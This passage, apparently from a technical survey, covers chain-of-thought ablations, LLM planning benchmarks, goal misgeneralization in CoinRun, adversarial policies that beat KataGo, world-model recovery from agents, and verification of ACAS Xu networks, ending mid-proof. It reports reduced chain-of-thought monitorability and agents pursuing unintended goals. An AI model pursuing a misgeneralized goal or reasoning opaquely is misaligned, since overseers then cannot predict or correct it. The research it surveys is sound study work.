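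Their main test is equivalent to following the dodecahedron through a series of random rotations. With sixty possible answers, guessing is right 1.7 percent of the time. They trained small transformers to write down the result after every rotation, and also gave the task in words to Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model.

| Model and task | With its chain | With the chain replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, up to 128 rotations | 100% | 1.5–1.9% |
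| Small transformer after reinforcement learning, 32 rotations | 71–80% | 1.4–1.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, 4 rotations | 62% | at most 3% |
| Qwen3-32B, 8 rotations | 29% | at most 3% |

The results for the small transformers fit the theory closely. Qwen3-32B needed its chain of thought, but the limit on shallow circuits cannot be the whole reason. Without the chain, it did just as badly on the equivalent of the dial, which a shallow circuit can solve. A deep network can also easily handle four rotations. The model probably never learned to do such calculations in one pass.

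He and colleagues then removed the chains of thought of four open models on mathematics problems. Each model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13 and 33 percent. On the 2024 problems of AIME, a harder American school competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points. The largest model solved the most MATH-500 problems without a chain, but the share of problems that depended on the chain was about the same across model sizes.

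When Qwen3-32B was given only the first 25, 50 or 75 percent of its reasoning on those AIME problems, it answered 13, 33 and 60 percent correctly. That partial reasoning already stated the answer in 16, 38 and 68 percent of cases. The model therefore usually did not have the answer before writing it down, which is evidence against the idea that it decides early and then adds reasoning that doesn't affect the answer.

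These tests may exaggerate the value of written reasoning, because they force an immediate answer from a model trained to reason first. A fairer comparison uses two versions of a model, one trained for each way of answering. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) makes such comparisons. On MATH-500, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well without extended reasoning as with it when both versions could use the same total number of tokens and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. The reasoning version had a clearer advantage on AIME. An agent can benefit from many quick attempts only if it can recognize the correct one, which is easy for a plan that a simulator can check but hard for a single action whose consequences appear later.

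### The disguised blocks world

Language models did poorly in early tests of planning. PlanBench, a collection of tasks by Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues, includes a blocks world and a "mystery" version of it that replaces the names of actions and facts with unrelated words. The renaming doesn't affect a classical planner, which never uses the meaning of a name, but a model that relies on familiar phrases from its training data should do much worse.

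Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) report later results in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They consider PlanBench's blocks-world tasks too easy for current models because the tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Their own 360 tasks cover eight domains, with up to 477 blocks in the blocks world. GPT-3.5 solved none of them. GPT-4.1 solved 20, but none after the team replaced every name with a random string. GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, solved 205 with the original names and 152 with the random strings.

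### The puzzle dispute of 2025

Shojaee and colleagues argued that reasoning models have a limit that such benchmarks do not show. They used four puzzles that become harder with every added piece: the Tower of Hanoi, blocks world, checker jumping, and River Crossing. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The models could use up to 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked every move.

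On the easiest puzzles, models without extended reasoning did at least as well and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped at medium difficulty. Beyond some size, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved the Towers of Hanoi in 18 percent of attempts with eight disks and in almost none with nine. Near that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution procedure into the prompt did not help.

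Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote largely with the language model Claude Opus. His best point is that six or more pairs cannot complete River Crossing with a boat that holds three, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as failing at impossible tasks. This does not explain every failure, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, who can cross in 11 moves.

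Lawsen also blamed the length of the required answers. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for the 4,095 moves of twelve disks but not for the 8,191 of thirteen. He admits that the collapse comes at far fewer disks, and suggests that models choose to stop, citing one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". That may be true of some answers, but stopping early does not explain why the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 50 of 255.

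A small error rate explains more. If each move is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect list of M moves is pᴹ. With p = 99.3 percent, a model completes 100 moves about half the time, the 255 moves for eight disks 17 percent of the time, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks less than once in a thousand attempts. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this kind of explanation by asking models for only the first part of the ten-disk solution and varying the number of moves. The prompt included a rule for choosing which disk to move, based on the position of the last 1 in the move's binary number, counted from the right. Move 12 is 1100, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the list grew, in a pattern consistent with small random errors accumulating.

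However, a constant error rate cannot be the full explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. Either each move must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew, or the model used a different method.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept answers short by asking for only a few Towers of Hanoi moves at a time, but the model still began to fail at about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks onward. In most trials they made no illegal moves but kept moving disks back and forth, like the robot that switched q on and off forever. After the team removed the impossible cases from River Crossing, the model reliably brought 100 pairs across in a boat that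 held four. It had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

The number of moves is thus a poor measure of how hard a planning problem is. The Towers of Hanoi mostly test whether a model can follow a simple routine for a long time without slipping. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, again describes a sharp collapse on long versions of the puzzle. *LEAD* (2026) includes a setting in which the model receives only the current position and returns one move, so it acts as a policy in the strict sense. Even a policy that chooses the right move 99.9 percent of the time would solve the ten-disk puzzle without an error in only 36 percent of attempts. When moves are reversible, an agent that checks the result after each move can undo such errors, provided it notices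 them.

### Results from 2026

Corrêa and colleagues provide better evidence about planning because their test tasks vary in kind as well as length. They checked each plan with a separate program and accepted any valid one. The table compares the strongest language model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 International Planning Competition, on 45 tasks per domain.

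| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| All | 234 | 245 | 231 |

The model did best in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats, such as Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) and Spanner (collecting tools and tightening nuts). It did worse than the planner in Sokoban, where one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In the blocks world, its written reasoning often put every block on the table and then built the required towers, so part of its success comes from applying known short rules rather than searching.

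The model's reasoning shows that it recognized the blocks world, Sokoban, Floortile and Transport from their structure alone, despite the random names, so it may have drawn on solutions from its training data. It never recognized the other four domains, yet it solved only seven fewer tasks in them when the names were randomized, so recognizing familiar puzzles can explain only part of the result.

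The comparison also leaves out computing resources. Each planner had 30 minutes, 8 gigabytes of memory and one processor core, and it often finished in seconds. DeepSeek-R1, another model in the test, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run, so solving a well-described problem with a language model takes far more hardware than solving it with a planner.

#### Shortest plans

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind looked at plan length in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. Their blocks-world tasks ask for one new tower built from blocks that are buried in other towers. Moving a block takes two actions, one to pick it up and one to put it down. If no two goal blocks share a tower and the bottom one already stands on the table, the shortest plan has

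2D + 2(k − 1)

actions, where k is the number of goal blocks and D the number of blocks on top of them. Three goal blocks with 5, 2 and 3 blocks on top need 24 actions.

Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100 goal blocks, while the planner LAMA had difficulty at about 25. But the planners had only 60 seconds per task, a thirtieth of the time Corrêa and colleagues allowed. The tasks also leave out the interference between goal blocks that makes shortest plans hard to find, so clearing each goal block and then stacking them is always optimal.

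When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each tower, the model still solved about 58 percent of the tasks, but it found a shortest plan in only 10 percent, down from 21 percent in the easier set. Its valid plans were typically 25 to 35 percent too long. Even in the easier set, only about a third of the valid plans were shortest, which is hard to reconcile with Bohnet and colleagues' claim that the model's successful plans stay exactly at the optimum. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that planners still have a decisive advantage when a plan has to be optimal.

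#### Handing the problem to a planner

An agent that can run programs can combine the two. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), language models write a formal description of each task in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, and a planner solves it. On four sets of PlanBench tasks, including the mystery blocks world, this raised the average success rate of GPT-5-mini from 77 to 92 percent and that of Gemini-2.5-flash from 75 to 90 percent. GPT-5.4 also improved greatly, reaching 100 percent on three of the four sets. Gemini-3-flash solved about 97 percent with or without this method.

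A planner is therefore most useful to a model that makes mistakes in long plans but can describe a problem accurately. If the model's description leaves out a fact or gets an action's requirements wrong, the planner may return a plan that solves the problem as described but not the actual problem.

### Learning how much to reason

Reasoning models already vary how much they write. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more when Corrêa and colleagues disguised the names, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues saw models reason less near the point of collapse. This looks like a mistake, although stopping early would be sensible if more reasoning would not have helped.

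In *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to make this decision directly. A language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, including some tokens that it never uses. Manvi, Hong and colleagues trained the scores of these unused tokens to predict how good the finished answer will be and how many more tokens the model needs. The prediction requires no extra forward pass, so it takes even less computation than the small gates that decide when a game or robot controller should plan.

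A control program uses these predictions to continue an attempt, abandon it or start another. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and a checker can pick out a correct answer, a second independent attempt raises the chance of success by p(1 − p). That is 25 percentage points when p is 50 percent, but less than 5 when p is 5 or 95 percent, so extra attempts help most on problems of medium difficulty. A doubtful attempt may still be worth finishing if it is almost done.

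On mathematics problems of mixed difficulty, the method was up to 12 percent more accurate than majority voting, while using the same or less computation on average. Majority voting generates a fixed number of answers and takes the most common one. Mathematics problems do not change while a model reasons, so these results do not measure the harm caused by delay.

### Turning reasoning back into stored responses

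#### Training on earlier reasoning

An agent can keep the result of a long deliberation through further training, as AlphaZero does when it trains its network on the results of its own search. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) describes many versions of this for language models. A program explores several lines of reasoning, an evaluator selects the good ones, and training makes the model more likely to produce them. During a search, the scores affect only the current problem, but training on the results also changes the model's answers to later problems.

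The examples can also come from an ordinary planner. For *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), the Fast-Forward planner solved 9,132 blocks-world tasks with 3 to 12 blocks, and a program turned the plans into text for training a language model. Training on these plans is amortized planning in the strict sense. The 30 percent of tasks set aside for testing have the same spread of plan lengths as the rest, so they test new arrangements but not longer plans.

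If training removes the written reasoning, the model is again limited to what it can compute in a single forward pass. He and colleagues measured this limit by training small transformers to answer the rotation problem directly, with the correct intermediate result supplied at every position. A two-layer network could follow about 8 rotations, a four-layer network about 30, and an eight-layer network about 110, regardless of input length. The limit rose almost fourfold with each doubling of the layers, so a deep network could do a good deal of reasoning in one pass. But it may not learn to do so, as Qwen3-32B's failure on four rotations suggests.

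He and colleagues also tried shortening the chain by training some networks to write only every second result, or fewer, but all of these networks did no better than guessing. Their theory implies that no training method can compress a chain to a few tokens if each step really depends on the one before. But it does allow a network to combine a few rotations at a time, so at least some of these failures probably came from training.

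#### Saved plans and skills

An agent can also store plans outside the network, as text or as short programs, and look them up by a description of the task. Voyager, a 2023 agent for the game Minecraft, kept working programs in a skill library of this kind. The costs follow the same formula as for Schoppers's cache. Suppose that planning from scratch takes 20,000 tokens, and that finding and adapting a saved plan takes 2,000. If 60 percent of tasks have a suitable plan, the average is

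2,000 + 0.4 × 20,000 = 10,000 tokens,

half the original cost. The saving disappears if fewer than one task in ten has a suitable plan.

The formula assumes that the agent can tell which plans are suitable. Two tasks with almost the same description can need different actions. In the three-block example, the robot should put A on B if B already stands on C, but not if B stands on the table. A program that matches tasks by similar wording could easily confuse the two, and the agent would then have to make a new plan after trying the wrong one. Where a simulator exists, checking the plan in it first catches such mistakes.

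Skills can also call other skills, like the macros described earlier, but each new skill then inherits any errors in the older ones.

#### Preparing answers in idle time

An agent can prepare likely answers while it waits for requests. This shortens the response time but usually increases the total computation. Suppose each answer takes one minute to compute, the agent prepares ten, and the next request matches one of them 80 percent of the time. The average response time falls from 60 seconds to 12, while the average computing time rises from 1 minute to 10.2. Preparation is more useful when several requests can draw on it, as with notes on a long document, and less useful when requests are hard to predict or the situation changes and makes the prepared answers wrong.

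#### Writing a program for the whole class

When a short rule exists, an agent can save the most tokens by writing it as a program. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Towers of Hanoi with 15 disks. The solution has 32,767 moves, which would take about 330,000 tokens to write out. The models used fewer than 5,000 tokens and were usually right, though he ran only a few trials. The same program works for any number of disks, and a computer running it avoids the occasional mistakes that ruin a long list of moves.

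Shojaee and colleagues asked whether the models could carry out the procedure themselves, so these results do not refute them. The procedure is also in many textbooks, so the models did not have to discover it. The rule-based policies that GPT-6 Astra wrote for Drexler and colleagues are a stronger test, though the policies' advantage over planners came entirely from domains that needed no search.

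## Predicting what a learned controller will do

A *learned controller* is a trained network, alone or combined with a planner, whose outputs a machine carries out as actions. Anyone with a copy can find out what it does in a particular state by running it there. It is harder to predict what it will do in states nobody has thought to try, and how well an observer can do so depends on how the controller computes its actions.

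### What an observer needs to know

An observer can predict what a lookup table controller will do in a given state by reading the row for that state, because the controller always takes the action listed there. The observer can't infer one row from another, so they have to read the row for every state they want to predict.

To predict what a planner will do in any state, the observer needs to know only its goal, its model of the actions and its search limit. Suppose the three-block planner has the goal of A on B and B on C, and gives up if it finds no plan of three moves or fewer. Nine of the thirteen states are within three moves of the goal, and the other four need four moves. The observer can predict success from the nine and failure from the four without running the planner. Predicting the exact moves may also require knowing how the planner chooses between equally short plans. The observer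 can predict mistakes too, since a planner whose model wrongly lists block C as too heavy to lift will never move C, whatever the goal.

To predict an amortized policy, an observer needs to know how the network generalizes from its training examples to other states, and hardly anyone does. The original planner's goal is an unreliable guide because the network only approximates the planner's answers, and does so better in some kinds of state than in others, as the Chess960 results suggest. Researchers have traced parts of the computation, including some look-ahead in chess networks, but nobody can yet combine these parts into a rule that predicts the network's moves. If the controller switches between a network and a planner, the observer must also know which will act.

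An observer can read a model's written reasoning, but it is only a partial record of the computation, and a single forward pass provides no such text. Monitorability is how well a reader can tell from the reasoning what the model is doing. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* says that in September 2026 OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in the chain-of-thought monitorability of GPT-6 Astra.

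### The devaluation test

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem in studying animals. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects the food, or because pressing has been rewarded in the past, and the two look the same to an observer. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* credits Anthony Dickinson and colleagues with the classic argument that planned and habitual behavior come from two separate systems.

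The devaluation test distinguishes goal-directed behavior from habit by changing the outcome's value. After a rat has learned to press a lever for food, the experimenter makes the food unattractive away from the lever, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. The rat then returns to the lever, which delivers no food during the test, so the rat can't learn from new presses that they earn food it no longer wants. If it presses less than before, its behavior depends on the food's current value, whereas if it keeps pressing as much, it is acting from habit.

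Rats typically pass this test early in training and fail it after extensive practice. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed a computational explanation in 2005, which *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* summarizes. One system plans with a model of what each action leads to. The other stores a value for each action without recording the outcome behind it. Both run in parallel, and the one with the less uncertain prediction controls behavior. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, control would shift with practice because stored values are poor at first and improve with experience, while the difficulty of the calculation always leaves some error in planning. The comparison of uncertainties is in effect a gate like those in the robot and game controllers described earlier.

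#### A worked example

Suppose a robot at a junction can turn left to a charging station worth 10 points or right to one worth 6. Both a planner and a controller with stored values turn left. Then a fault reduces the left station's worth to 1. An engineer updates the value in the robot's list of stations but does not retrain anything.

| Controller | Value of left | Value of right | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
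| Either one, before the fault | 10 | 6 | left |
| Planner, after the fault | 1 | 6 | right |
| Stored values, after the fault | 10 | 6 | left |

The planner looks up the station at the end of each corridor, so it changes its choice at once. The stored value of turning left is the number 10, with no link to the station, so the new entry does not affect it.

Experience can correct the stored value, but slowly. If each trip closes a tenth of the gap between the stored value and the actual reward, the value of turning left falls to 9.1, then 8.3, and drops below 6 after the sixth trip. If there is a door halfway along the corridor, and the robot learns the value of turning left from a stored value for the door, the door's value has to change first, and the value of turning left takes fifteen trips to drop below 6.

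#### Testing a network

The same test works on a trained network if the experimenter keeps the weights fixed, changes the goal or the rewards, and observes its actions in states where that change alters the best action. The result needs careful interpretation.

A network with no input for the goal cannot respond to a new one. The chess network that played Horde, for instance, received only the board. A network that takes the goal as an input, like GC-IDM, may respond immediately because its training covered many goals. Passing the test then shows that its actions depend on the goal, but does not show that it compares possible futures. Goals and rewards well outside the training range make a stricter test.

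A planner that relies on a value network can also fail. In the door example, a planner that searches only as far as the door and reads the stored value there still finds 10 on the left. It has to search as far as the station to find the 1. In general, such a planner responds at once to a change within reach of its search and acts as before when a change lies beyond it.

### The coin at the end of the level

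Persistent responses are easy to miss when a controller performs well on average. A well-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, against a wall. The only reward was 10 points for taking the coin. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably, but when the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

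They call this *goal misgeneralization*: the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the intended one. Falling into a pit would be a more ordinary failure of skill. The test resembles devaluation because moving the coin makes the end of the level worthless. During training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same score in every level, so an observer could not have told which one described the agent, even from a perfect record on any number of training levels.

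The agent's value estimates would not have helped either. The agent had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the end of the level, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave the highest value to a position just in front of the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. The actor's behavior fits the goal "go right", while the critic's estimates fit "get to the wall", and neither fits "get the coin".

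In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time. The training data were consistent with pursuing either color or shape, so its choice depended on which feature this kind of network learns more readily, and an observer of an amortized policy usually doesn't know that.

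#### More varied training

Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralization became much less common when just 2 percent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and the agent then found coins wherever they were placed. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that kept learning on levels with moved coins without receiving any information about rewards there.

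The first two remedies require the designer to know which features to separate. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the designer doesn't know. In its main example, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1 percent of the training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 points on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may produce this mouse. If the cheese is elsewhere in 99 percent of the levels the mouse meets later, and it loses 0.8 points on each of those, its average loss is about 0.79. No fixed percentage of unusual training levels is enough in every case, because the percentage needed depends on how close training comes to the best possible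 score.

Their alternative is to let an adversary choose the training levels by looking for the highest *regret*, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible one. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary selects those levels until the mouse improves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the agent's highest regret is within a small margin of the minimum, its average score is within the same margin of the best possible one on any mixture of the available levels. In their experiments, existing methods of this type were more robust than training on random levels but still failed sometimes. The guarantee requires a correct reward in every level and covers only levels that the designer can generate.

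### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

An opponent can search for the states in which a controller fails, whereas the CoinRun test moved the coin at random. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, searched for such states in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a network with tree search, much like AlphaZero, and plays far better than the best humans. Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, with about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

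In Go, a connected group of stones is captured when no empty point touches it. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its winning probability is typically above 99 percent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. The attacker otherwise plays so badly that it loses to human amateurs.

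KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon lost almost every game, but after further training it won again with a slightly different ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defenses. In one, KataGo's network and the attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the network with a transformer, in case the weakness came from the way the original design builds its evaluation from local patterns.

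The table shows how often the attacker won. A visit is one simulation in KataGo's tree search. The attackers from the fifth row onward had further training.

| Go program | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | no search | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
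| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| Network after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The first six rows come from Wang and colleagues and the others from Tseng and colleagues, except for the 27 percent, which comes from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's account of the same research. The rates for 100,000 visits or more are based on only 40 or 50 games each. The attackers also differ, so the higher rate against the 2024 version does not mean that KataGo had become weaker. Each defense made attacks somewhat harder, but none made KataGo safe from a newly trained attacker. The December 2023 version also had a weakness unrelated to rings, in which it gave away two stones for no reason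 and then could not legally recapture.

#### What more search repaired

Wang and colleagues found that KataGo judged the decisive positions more accurately with more search. In every pair of table rows for the same version, the attacker won less often when KataGo used more visits. A new attacker won 81 percent of its games against the network from the nine rounds of training when that network used 512 visits, but only 4 percent when it used 4,096. But the stronger attacker in the table still won 42 percent against the same network at 65,536 visits.

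Search also did not remove the original weakness. KataGo still lost most of the games in which it used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. This is probably because the search uses the same network to evaluate the last position in each branch. If the capture lies beyond those positions, further simulations mostly repeat the network's error. The robot whose search stops at the door has the same problem. Once a branch reaches the capture, the search can correct the estimate, but the ring may already be lost by then.

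Knowing the weakness made KataGo quite predictable. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a program, won more than 90 percent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. KataGo's results against ordinary opponents had not revealed the weakness. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited it before. The newest version tested dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not hold for current Go programs.

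### Recovering a model of the world from an agent's choices

If an agent is good at many different tasks, its behavior must at least reflect how its world works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a formal version of this intuition. Anyone who can give a sufficiently competent agent new goals and see which actions it chooses can reconstruct the probabilities that govern its environment.

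The theorem makes these assumptions about the environment:

- it has a finite number of states and at least two actions;
- the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the probabilities do not change over time;
- the agent observes the complete state.

The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible chance is 60 percent, the agent must succeed at least 54 percent of the time.

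#### How the reconstruction works

Suppose a lever works 30 percent of the time and the observer wants to learn this from the agent. The observer sets a goal that the agent can reach in two ways. It succeeds if it presses a red button and the lever then works at most k times in 50 tries, or if it presses a green button and the lever then works more than k times. The agent has to commit with its first action, so its choice of button shows which result its policy favors.

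When k is 14, the green option has a 55 percent chance of success. When k is 15, the red option has a 57 percent chance. A perfect agent therefore switches from green to red between these two values. The observer can infer from this switch that the lever works about 15 times in 50, without ever watching the lever. The observer can build a complete model by asking similar questions about every state, action and result.

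For a true probability p, the error is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Each try adds two subgoals (pulling the lever and getting the required result) and the button adds one, so n is 101. With δ = 0.1, the estimate for the lever is within about 7 percentage points of the truth. For an event with a probability of 0.1 percent, the estimate can be off by up to about 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the probability itself. The agent may therefore have learned nothing useful about rare events, which often matter most for safety.

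The result depends on long goals. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover the probabilities from agents that care only about the next state, because such an agent can act optimally whatever the probabilities are. They also tested their method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals, but the average error still shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents mastered longer goals.

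*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose randomly and to partly observed environments. Random choices reveal less, so in a fully observed environment the limit for the lever is about 11 percentage points instead of 7, and it applies only if δ is below one half.

#### Objections

The theorem is about information in the agent's policy, and Richens and colleagues stress that it does not show whether the agent uses a model to plan. An enormous table with a good response for every state and every such goal would satisfy the theorem as well as a planner would. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model" surprisingly ambiguous, since researchers apply it to video generators and learned simulators as well as to models that predict the effects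 of actions. In the theorem, it means only a set of approximate transition probabilities.

There are also practical obstacles. Few controllers accept goals as elaborate as the one with the buttons. Even the test environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and a blocks world with ten blocks has 59 million states. Above all, the theorem assumes the agent is competent across many long goals, and whether it is competent is a large part of what an observer wants to find out. The CoinRun agent received no goal, so the theorem does not apply to it.

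#### How far the model helps

A recovered model would be most useful where people have no accurate model of their own. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting one from a capable agent and using it to check whether plans are safe. They also describe a version of the theorem in which the agent acts competently according to its own model, which may be wrong. Asking the same questions then recovers that model, so an observer could predict the errors that follow from it. This requires the agent's choices to be largely consistent with a single model, which an observer cannot assume of a trained network.

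To predict what a planner will do, an observer needs to know its goal and search limit as well as its model, and a network may not act like a planner at all. The rules of Go determine the effect of every move, so everyone already has a perfect model of the game, but this did not help anyone foresee that KataGo would misjudge a ring of stones.

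## Proving properties of a learned controller

Tests only cover the states somebody tries, which is why the Go program KataGo played well for years before anyone found its weakness with rings of stones. A proof can also cover untried states, but how much work it takes depends on the claim. Checking one plan is easy, and checking a table means going through every row. Proving that a network has some property for every input in a range is hard.

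### Plans, tables and ranges of inputs

A program checks a plan by simulating its actions in a model of the world, starting from the current state. It confirms that each action is possible at the point where it occurs and that the final state meets the goal. This takes one step per action, so checking the solution to Sussman's anomaly takes three steps. The check doesn't depend on where the plan came from, so it works equally well for plans from a planner or a language model.

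The check is reliable only if the model is accurate. If somebody has glued C to A, but the model still allows the robot to move any clear block, the plan passes the check but the robot fails on its first move. The check also covers only the expected sequence of events, so it does not show what the robot would do after a baby knocks the tower over.

A table does cover such accidents. The three-block table also lists how many moves are left in each state, which makes it easy to check. For each row, a checker carries out the stored action in the model and looks up the row for the resulting state. If that row always has fewer moves left, the robot reaches the goal from every state, because the number cannot fall forever. At a million rows per second, the same check takes about a minute for ten blocks. For twenty blocks, it would take more than 10,000 years even at a billion rows per second.

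A proof about a network whose inputs are speeds and angles has to cover a whole range of inputs at once. The network can't be checked row by row the way a table can, because it could respond differently at untested speeds between any two tested ones.

### A table too large for the aircraft

The best-studied example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes how its table of responses became a set of neural networks.

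The system uses seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It gives one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed, and the others are weak turns (1.5 degrees per second) or strong turns (3 degrees per second) to the left or right.

The designers computed the responses in advance by dynamic programming, which works backwards from possible outcomes. The resulting table was hundreds of gigabytes. Removing grid points where the scores changed little reduced it to 120 million states with five scores each, which still took more than 2 gigabytes. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so the designers needed a representation smaller than about 120 megabytes that could run on the older ones.

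Julian and colleagues first tried decision trees. With up to 100 megabytes of storage, the trees' advisories differed from the table's in more than 6 percent of states. A network with about 600,000 parameters took up 2.4 megabytes and differed in 2.02 percent, or about 2.4 million of the 120 million states. Training the network was amortized planning in the strict sense, since it learned from a planning program's answers.

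The network took 50 times as long as the table to make each decision, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine times to loss of vertical separation. Only one of them runs in any given state, which made the set slightly faster than the table.

In simulations, the first set of small networks had 25 percent more near-collisions than the table. After two changes to the training, their near-collision rate fell to 1.45 per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table. The difference is about 20 near-collisions over the 10 million simulated encounters, so the networks were about as safe as the table. They also reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did.

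Julian and colleagues compared the large network with the table at every grid point. At 0.6 milliseconds per forward pass, this comparison takes about 20 hours on one computer, and much less on graphics processors. But real sensor readings usually fall between grid points. For those readings, the table uses the nearest point, while a network computes a new answer that the comparison did not cover.

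### A proof with two neurons

The ACAS Xu networks consist of *rectified linear units* (ReLUs). Each unit calculates a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is *active* and passes the sum on; if it is negative, the unit is *inactive* and passes on 0. Once we know which units are active, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can find its largest and smallest values.

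Two such units are enough for the control law with three regions from the earlier example of explicit model predictive control. With the state x as input, they compute

a = max(0, x + 2) and b = max(0, x − 2),

and the controller's output is

u = 1 − a/2 + b/2.

Suppose we want to prove that u stays between −1 and 1 for every x from −4 to 4.

1. *Bound the inputs of each unit.* Since x + 2 lies between −2 and 6, a lies between 0 and 6. Since x − 2 lies between −6 and 2, b lies between 0 and 2. Treating a and b as independent, we find that u lies between −2 and 2, which is not enough for the proof.
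2. *Split on active and inactive units.* There are four combinations. If a is inactive and b active, x must be at most −2 and at least 2, which is impossible.
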